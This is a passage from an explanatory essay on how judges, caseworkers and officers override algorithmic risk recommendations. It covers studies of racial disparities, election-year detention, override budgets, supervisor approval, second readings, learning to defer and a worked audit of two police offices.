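Even this does not prove that judges punished people for being Black, because the comparison accounts for sex, age, marriage and employment but not for everything that came up in court, such as remorse or harm to the victim. Still, those unmeasured facts would have to be much worse for Black defendants on average to explain a gap this large, and there is no particular reason in Stevenson and Doleac's results to think that they were.

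It also does not show that the tool caused the disparity. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in racial disparities across the state after courts adopted the tool, although their estimates allow for a 12 per cent relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same scores.

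It is less clear which recommendations judges overrode unequally. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants among people with the highest risk scores, but found no statistically significant gap among people with low scores. Yi-Jen Ho's study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions did find a gap among low-risk people. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges refused alternatives to jail more often for Black offenders, whose jail terms were on average a month longer than those of similar white offenders.

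Ho also found that about 26 per cent of the people judges jailed against the tool's advice later reoffended, compared with 14 per cent of those they diverted in line with it. Ho takes this as evidence that judges should follow the tool more often. But judges may have jailed people who were riskier than their scores suggested, so some of these overrides may have been justified. Researchers would need to compare the reoffending figures by race, and allow for any effect of jail itself, to tell whether the overrides were equally justified for Black and white offenders.

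### When overrides narrow a racial gap

Allegheny County's child protection workers, by contrast, seem to have used their discretion in a way that reduced racial disparity. Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors studied four years of decisions by the county's hotline staff in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of reports selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

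Albright's figures for Kentucky can be roughly compared with Allegheny's. Black defendants in Kentucky had higher average scores, so if the recommendation alone had determined bail, they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so the judges' discretion widened a small gap. Discretion in Allegheny also left a gap of about 9 points, but workers there had narrowed a large one.

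These totals cover people with all scores, so they do not show how officials treated two people with the same score. Random overrides can even narrow a racial gap in the totals. Suppose a tool recommends investigating 70 per cent of reports about Black children and 50 per cent of those about white children. Workers follow it in a random half of cases and ignore it in the rest, where they investigate 60 per cent of reports about each group. Overall, they then investigate 65 per cent of reports about Black children and 55 per cent of those about white children. The gap has halved even though nobody tried to correct the tool.

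Allegheny's workers probably did more than override the tool at random. They told the researchers that they considered the whole case and adjusted for the tool's limitations. But the smaller gap alone would not prove it. In Kentucky, random overrides would have made the 3.3-point gap smaller, so they cannot explain what happened there.

A fair result is also harder to define in child protection. Lenient bail benefits the defendant, whereas an investigation might rescue a child or put an innocent family through weeks of suspicion. A narrower gap could mean that fewer Black families suffer needless intrusion, that more Black children remain in danger, or some of both. Finding out which would require knowing what happened to the children.

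These results may not apply to other agencies. Kentucky's gap arose because its Black defendants were concentrated in particular counties, so a state with more evenly mixed courts might not have one. Kentucky's judges are also elected, unlike hotline workers. Virginia's judges were deciding on punishment, where they may properly consider more than risk, and they were using a tool that courts adopted more than twenty years ago. Allegheny's workers could narrow the gap by 11 points only because their tool would have produced such a large one. The same habits might achieve little with a tool whose recommendations hardly differed by race.

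### Before and after an election

The same judge can also treat the same kind of defendant differently from one month to the next. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards.

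The cut-off formula used earlier suggests why. A judge who considers a release that goes wrong three times as bad as a needless detention will jail defendants whose risk is above 25 per cent. If the prospect of hostile publicity raises the ratio to nine, the cut-off falls to 10 per cent. The judge would then release a defendant with a 15 per cent risk in September or December, but jail the same defendant in late October.

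Judges overrode the tool less often before elections and detained more defendants, but Angelova and colleagues found little change in the rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested again. A higher acceptance rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and the extra detention is hard to justify if it hardly improved public safety.

Officials can also use a tool less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found signs of this among Virginia judges who were given risk scores, and Riley cites research in which the benefits of pretrial tools faded within months. Someone with a low score may therefore have had a better chance of avoiding jail when the tool was new.

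### Saving overrides for later

Some officials can make only a limited number of overrides. Virginia's pretrial officers are supposed to override recommendations in fewer than 15 per cent of cases, and a caseworker who finds one family better housing uses up a place that another family might have had. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a perfectly rational official would ration limited overrides.

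In their model, an official makes a series of decisions and may override up to a fixed number of times. At each decision, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, and an override gives it to the other household. The gain from overriding, Δ, is how much more the better-off household would benefit from the place, or zero if it would not benefit more.

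The official should save an override if it is likely to do more good later. With τ decisions left, including the current one, and k overrides left, the rule is to override when the gain is positive and

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

V is the total benefit the official can expect from the remaining decisions, so the right-hand side is the value of having one more override available for those decisions.

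Suppose an official has two decisions to make and can override the algorithm only once. Half the time, overriding would gain nothing. A quarter of the time it would gain 2, and a quarter of the time 10. The average gain is 3, so an override saved for the second decision is worth 3. The official should therefore turn down a gain of 2 at the first decision but accept it at the second, when there is no later decision to save the override for. Two households that would benefit equally get different answers, although the official has followed the policy with the highest average gain.

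If the possible gains were 5 and 7 instead of 2 and 10, the average would still be 3, but the official should now override at the first decision whether the gain is 5 or 7. Waiting is better when a few cases offer exceptionally large gains, while the official should act early when most gains are similar. Multiplying every gain by 1,000 would not change when to override, because the value of waiting would grow by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of decisions and overrides, under fairly general assumptions about how the gains vary.

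A monthly cap on overrides can lead officers to treat identical cases differently, which is a serious problem when the decisions are about someone's safety. An officer might refuse a woman extra protection on the 3rd, to save an override for a worse case, but grant it to another woman in the same situation on the 30th. An officer who is quick to override would grant the first request and have no overrides left for the second.

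### Vacancies and Mondays in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was more stable but scarce. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers reconstructed their usual rule afterwards by fitting a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They counted every placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

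Overrides varied with the number of people who had recently moved out of transitional housing and shelters. Among households that the usual rule would have sent to transitional housing, the odds of going to a shelter instead were 19 per cent lower when departures from transitional housing in the previous week were one standard deviation (4.4) higher. If a fifth of these households normally went to shelters, that would mean a fall to about 17 per cent. The odds were 16 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in departures from shelters.

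The odds of an override in either direction were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24 per cent lower at weekends. Overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in November, December or June. An earlier study of the same system found that caseworkers departed from the usual rule more often for households with less acute needs.

The calendar pattern resembles what the model predicts when most gains are similar, but Pokharel and colleagues rightly treat it as only a description. Families who wait through the weekend may be worse off by Monday, so caseworkers may have better reasons to depart from the usual rule that day.

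The vacancy pattern is also weaker evidence about discretion than it seems. The tree predicts a placement from facts about the household, not from whether a bed is free. If a caseworker sends a family to a shelter because transitional housing is full, the placement counts as an override even though the caseworker has not exercised much judgement. The researchers argue that the pattern does not merely reflect which places were available, because they compared households with the same predicted placement, but that comparison does not control for availability.

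A family that got no housing last week because every bed was full was unlucky, but keeping a bed empty this week to treat the next family equally would help nobody. A family has a much stronger complaint if it missed out only because it came on a Wednesday, when caseworkers were less willing to depart from the usual rule.

### Two brothers with the same file

Suppose police arrest two brothers for the same burglary. They have the same record, score and facts in their files, but one goes home and the other goes to jail. If their risk is close to the cut-off, both decisions may be reasonable, because jailing and releasing people at that level of risk do about equal harm on average. If their risk is far from the cut-off, at least one decision was probably a mistake, though the comparison alone does not show which.

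One way to test a difference in how two half-brothers are treated is to ask whether the official could explain it to the one in jail. "Your brother took the last place in the treatment programme" is at least a reason. "You appeared three weeks before my election" and "you got Judge Brown" are not. No judge would say "you are Black and he is white", though a judge might act on that difference without noticing.

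This test is bad at detecting the kind of inequality Albright found in Kentucky. If the brothers were arrested in different counties, each judge could honestly say that he treats everyone in his court alike. Their lawyers would find nothing wrong in either file, and a reviewer who examined each decision alone might well approve both. The racial gap shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions from different courts, which a jailed defendant cannot do.

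## Can rules and records make overrides consistent?

An agency that keeps good records can compare thousands of decisions from different courts, which a jailed defendant cannot do. It can also try to prevent unjustified differences by listing acceptable reasons for an override, making officials write down their reasons, requiring a supervisor's approval or limiting the number of overrides. Detention centres for teenagers in the United States have used several of these methods, with mixed results.

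### Lists of permitted reasons

When American police ask to detain a teenager, staff in many places fill in a short form that adds up points and recommends release or detention. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide from a charity that helps local agencies reform detention, advises judges, prosecutors, public defenders, police and probation staff to design the form together. They agree on how many points each offence carries, which cases call for detention regardless of the score, and what can justify an override.

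In Virginia's version, a felony against a person carries 15 points, enough by itself for detention, while most other felonies carry 7. The guide also tells designers to decide in advance whether burgling an empty home should score the same as burgling an occupied one. If they decide that it should, an officer who overrides the score because he or she disagrees would, by Aristotle's test, be overruling the designers rather than filling a gap they left.

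The wording of a permitted reason can favour overrides in one direction. Hennepin County's *Juvenile detention center intake* summarises the procedure in Minneapolis and its suburbs. Teenagers who score 3 to 14 go home, and those who score 15 to 28 stay until a court hearing or judicial review. Staff or police can request an override if they feel that extenuating circumstances could affect public safety. This readily justifies detaining a low scorer but hardly helps a high scorer who is ill. The Casey guide is more balanced because it accepts that a child's age or mental condition may outweigh even a rule that requires detention.

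A list also fails if officials can avoid it by ticking "other". Voices for Children, a Nebraska advocacy group, describes a study of 1,191 young people whom the state detained in the year from September 2013. The state's form had scored 578 of them for release. "Other" was the recorded reason for 65.8 per cent of the overrides, or about 380 cases. When officers chose it, they most often wrote that the child might run away. But the form already scores the risk of missing court, so some of these officers were probably counting the same risk twice.

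Removing "other" from the list of override reasons would be worse than keeping it, because nobody can list in advance every unusual fact that the algorithm might miss. The agency could instead require officers who choose "other" to state a fact that a colleague could check, such as "has a bus ticket to Denver for tonight" rather than "flight risk."

### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

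Written reasons let a supervisor, court or researcher see why an official departed from a recommendation. They also take time to write, so a rule that requires them for only one choice makes the other choice easier. The UK Home Office reportedly built this fault into its "Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases" (IPIC) tool. IPIC searches immigration records using set conditions and recommends the next action for staff to consider in a person's case.

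The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one without explanation. They also had less time to change an acceptance than a rejection, so wrong acceptances were harder to correct. If each explanation takes three minutes, an official can save half an hour by accepting ten doubtful recommendations.

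The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's reply that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in a separate casework system. The ICO accepted this account and let the department keep other details secret because they might help people evade immigration control.

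Having no targets removes one kind of pressure on staff, and the second system gives them another chance to notice a mistake. But neither makes rejecting a recommendation as easy as accepting it.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC's recommendations can affect. Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, while the Home Office says that IPIC only recommends which cases staff should work on first. Both could be right, because a tool can recommend someone for a review of bail conditions without proposing what the conditions should be. In that case, a wrong recommendation would do less damage than a wrong decision, but it could still bring enforcement staff to the wrong person. Privacy International (2025) then made a formal complaint about the department's recommendation tools.

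Requiring a reason for every decision can produce hundreds of identical sentences. If staff accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations, they would have to write 950 extra explanations. Asking for a reason after a random tenth of acceptances would require only about 95, and staff would not know in advance which ones they would have to explain.

### A supervisor's approval

In California, the Orange County Probation Department's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022) allows only supervisors and managers to override its result. It instructs other officers to trust the result and to seek guidance when they have questions. This should reduce differences between officers, because fewer people make exceptions. But supervisors may hear only about cases that officers doubt, and officers who have learned to trust the result may doubt very few.

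Nebraska lets probation officers override its detention risk assessment in either direction if a supervisor approves. The need for approval has not made overrides rare. Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study*, examined 5,604 intakes and found that officers had requested an override in 2,258, or 40 per cent. A 2016 evaluation had found an override rate of 45 per cent.

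Requiring approval improves decisions only if supervisors can tell good overrides from bad ones. Suppose officers propose 50 overrides, of which 30 would correct a mistake and 20 would create one. Approving all of them would leave 10 fewer mistakes than approving none. A supervisor who approves 24 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones raises that gain to 14. A supervisor who approves 60 per cent of each kind lets through 18 good and 12 bad, which cuts the gain to 6, despite refusing 20 requests where the first supervisor refused 16.

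Supervisors may also share the bias they are supposed to check. At US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, supervisors overruled more of their officers' decisions to release people after the tool stopped recommending release. An agency could reduce this risk by sending some requests to a supervisor in another office, who would not have to answer locally if a release went wrong.

### Limits on override rates

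A limit on override rates is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge individual cases. Virginia's guideline for pretrial officers is an override rate of 15 per cent. One officer told Riley that the state had questioned how freely he used overrides. The state never sanctioned him, but he understood that somebody reviewed his compliance rate "from time to time".

If Nebraska had imposed the same limit, it would have had to refuse about 1,400 of the 2,258 requests. Decisions would have been more uniform, but they would have followed a poor tool. Hamilton and colleagues found that the form predicted missed court dates and new offences too weakly to meet the field's standards. Officers also lacked confidence in its ability to identify high-risk young people, and some were confused about how to score it. Their distrust was partly justified, but this does not prove that their overrides were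 better than the form's recommendations.

It is therefore more useful to treat a high override rate as a warning than as an offence. The agency should find out whether the officials, the form or the cut-off is at fault. The Casey guide gives agencies a way to do this, since it treats disputed point values as provisional, tests them on real cases and calls for a yearly review of the form.

Limits work especially badly for individual officials with few cases. Suppose an officer has good reason to override in 10 per cent of cases over the long run. In a batch of 20 cases, that officer will exceed a 15 per cent limit about 13 per cent of the time by chance. A colleague who should have overridden four times but never did will not be flagged.

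Officials can also get around a limit on overrides by using their discretion in ways the limit does not cover. Riley classifies overrides by whether formal rules govern them, whether they leave a record that identifies the officer, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. A limit applies only to formal, recorded overrides. In one place with no formal override, the head of pretrial services attended the judges' meetings and found a way to add her supervisors' written accounts to the case files. Kentucky calculates scores in state-run call centres, which makes the inputs more uniform, but its officers still write reports that can persuade a judge to ignore the score.

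### Second readings

An agency can test consistency more directly by giving some cases to a second official who does not know what the first one decided. The sample should include decisions that followed the tool. For example, if an office overrode the tool in 100 of 1,000 decisions and followed it in the other 900, the second official could review 50 from each group.

| | Cases read again | Second official disagrees | Estimate for the whole office |
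|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Acceptances | 50 of 900 | 5 | 90 |

The second official disputes a larger share of overrides (40 per cent) than of acceptances (10 per cent), but acceptances still account for 90 of the estimated 130 disputed decisions. An agency that reviewed only overrides would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

The Home Office says that it checks IPIC's data and rules every year by drawing a random sample from a rule or feature. As the department describes it, this check tests the tool. A separate exercise would be needed to find out whether a second caseworker would have accepted the same recommendations. Asking organisations whether they check outputs can't replace such tests. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84 per cent said that they check automated outputs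 and 67 per cent reported significant checking, but these figures don't show how many mistakes the organisations found.

Two officials can agree and both be wrong. If everybody in an office distrusts defendants without telephones, a second reader from the same office will approve decisions that rest on this weak evidence. Readers from other offices are better, but they still depend on the file. If the first officer never wrote down that a woman seemed terrified when her husband rang, later readers cannot consider it.

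### Learning to defer

Sampling at random wastes some of the second readers' time on easy cases. An agency could instead train a model to identify which cases need a person, a method called learning to defer. Unlike an ordinary prediction model, this model can pass a case to a person instead of producing an answer.

The simplest way to choose is to compare likely errors. For a case with recorded facts x, let e_M(x) be the model's chance of being wrong, e_H(x) the person's chance of being wrong, and c the cost of the person's time, measured on the same scale. The model should pass the case on when

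e_M(x) > e_H(x) + c.

This differs from giving a person every case in which the model is unsure, because the person may do even worse on those. In an invented example, there are 100 cases of each type and the person's time costs nothing.

| Type of case | Model's errors | Official's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Long, well-recorded history | 10 | 20 |
| Recent threats described in free text | 30 | 15 |
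| Hardly any information | 40 | 45 |

The model and the official each make 80 errors when deciding alone. If the official decides the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, which are those with hardly any information, the total rises to 85. If the official instead decides the cases with recent threats, the total falls to 65.

The result depends on knowing how good the official is at each type of case. An average of 15 errors might come from one officer who makes 5 and another who makes 25, so the case should go to the first officer rather than to just any officer. The official's skill must also stay the same once the system is running. An official who now receives only difficult cases may tire or lose the sense of what an ordinary case looks like. If the errors on recent threats rose from 15 to 32, the total would be 82, slightly worse than using the model alone.

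Researchers can estimate human skill in a laboratory by giving people cases with known answers. Estimating a judge's skill in a bail court is much harder because of the selective labels problem, and estimates from the mid-Atlantic city were imprecise even with several hundred cases per judge. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, who introduced the term "learning to defer" in a 2018 paper, tested their method partly on COMPAS records. They simulated the human decision-makers, so their results cannot show how real judges would respond to a stream of hard cases.

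European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each X-ray. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system sent most X-rays to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The AI procedure reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers. The system chose cases by risk, without learning each radiologist's strengths, and it also marked suspicious areas on the images. The trial is therefore good evidence for directing radiologists' attention to the cases that need it most, but it did not test learning to defer.

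The Swedish design is also easier to adapt to decisions about rights. If a model decided every case it did not pass to an official, many cases would be decided without a human, which European law restricts. An agency can avoid this by having an official decide every case and using the model only to choose which cases go to a second official. It should send some cases to a second official at random, since the model will not select cases whose danger it cannot detect. Deferral determines only who looks at a case, so two officials who receive the same case can still reach opposite conclusions.

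### An audit of two offices

Suppose two police offices each assess 200 women whose scores fall in the same low band. Office A raises the risk level of 30 women (15 per cent), and office B raises that of 6 (3 per cent). An auditor wants to know whether a woman's protection depends on which office she went to.

The gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is

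√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 points. The gap is more than four times as large, so chance is an unlikely cause. A reasonable range for the underlying gap is 6.5 to 17.5 points. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent of one another, which would be wrong if one unusually cautious officer had handled most of office A's cases.

Next, the auditor has to compare the women's circumstances. Office A may serve an area where more women report threats that name a time or place, a detail the form does not record.

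| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a specific threat | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, raised | 24 (60%) | 6 (60%) |
| Women without one | 160 | 190 |
| Of these, raised | 6 (4%) | 0 |

Both offices raised 60 per cent of the women with a specific threat. If office B had received office A's cases and kept its own habits, it would have raised 24 women instead of 6. The different mix of cases therefore accounts for 18 of office A's 24 extra overrides, or 9 of the 12 percentage points between the offices. The other 3 points come from the six women whom office A raised without such a threat. If the two offices treated these women alike, all six would be in office A less than 1 per cent of the time, so the offices probably still differ somewhat in practice.

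This comparison depends on how complete the notes are. Officers in office B may have heard just as many threats but written them down only when they intended to raise the level. The files would then make the two offices look more alike than they are. The auditor can check by having someone listen to recorded interviews from both offices without knowing which office they came from. The auditor can also compare how many women in each office fall into the low band, since officers in office B might be answering "yes" to doubtful questions and so moving women out of the band without an override.

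The auditor should then read the reasons. If those recorded for office A's six extra overrides are facts such as a stolen key or a stranger watching the house, office B may be missing things it ought to notice. If the only reason given is "officer concerned", office A may be acting on hunches. The auditor should also ask why the two offices left 20 women with specific threats at the low level. The offices were consistent, since each left 40 per cent of such women there, but both may have been wrong.

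Outcomes will probably not settle the question. Suppose 15 of office A's 200 women suffer another attack within a year, compared with 11 of office B's 200. The gap is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.5, so it could easily be due to chance. Office A may also handle more dangerous cases, and protection may have prevented some attacks on the women whose risk rating it raised. Even without these complications, the auditor would need almost 1,900 cases from each office for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in attacks from 6 to 4 per cent.

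Finally, the auditor should repeat the comparison for different groups of women. But office B had only six overrides, so most of these comparisons will include too few cases to mean much.

### When a reason becomes a question on the form

If officers keep citing specific threats, the agency should consider adding a question about them. But officers may often cite a reason that doesn't help predict attacks. To find out, the agency has to record for a while whether each woman has received such a threat, including women whose risk level nobody raised, and then check whether the threats predict attacks among women with the same score.

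Some overrides recur because of problems that adding factors or data to the tool would not solve. In Nebraska, 11.7 per cent of the overrides that led to detention happened because a parent would not take the child home. Adding points for an unwilling parent would make the form recommend detention for children who had scored for release but needed somewhere else to stay. Riley met a pretrial officer who wanted to keep homeless heroin users in jail because they might die outside. The tool predicted missed court dates and new arrests, so her reason reflected a disagreement about the tool's purpose, which more data could not resolve.

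Adding a good reason for overrides to the form also changes which overrides remain. Suppose officers make 100 overrides a year, 60 because of specific threats and 40 for miscellaneous reasons. They are right in 45 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, or 61 per cent overall. Once the form covers threats properly, only the 40 miscellaneous overrides remain, and the success rate falls to 40 per cent. A manager who watched that rate would think the officers had become worse, although their judgment is as good as before and the agency makes better decisions overall.

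The remaining overrides may deserve more scrutiny, but the agency should be careful about abolishing them, because the next important fact will also first appear as a miscellaneous reason. The agency will not discover that fact if nobody can act on it or write it down.

A rule like Spain's could also stop officers from raising a woman's level because of a threat, even if the form's yes-or-no answer hid how serious the threat was. The rule could allow an override when a recorded fact is unusually serious and the officer explains what the form's answer leaves out. Some officers would use this exception to count ordinary threats twice, so these overrides would be good candidates for a second reading.
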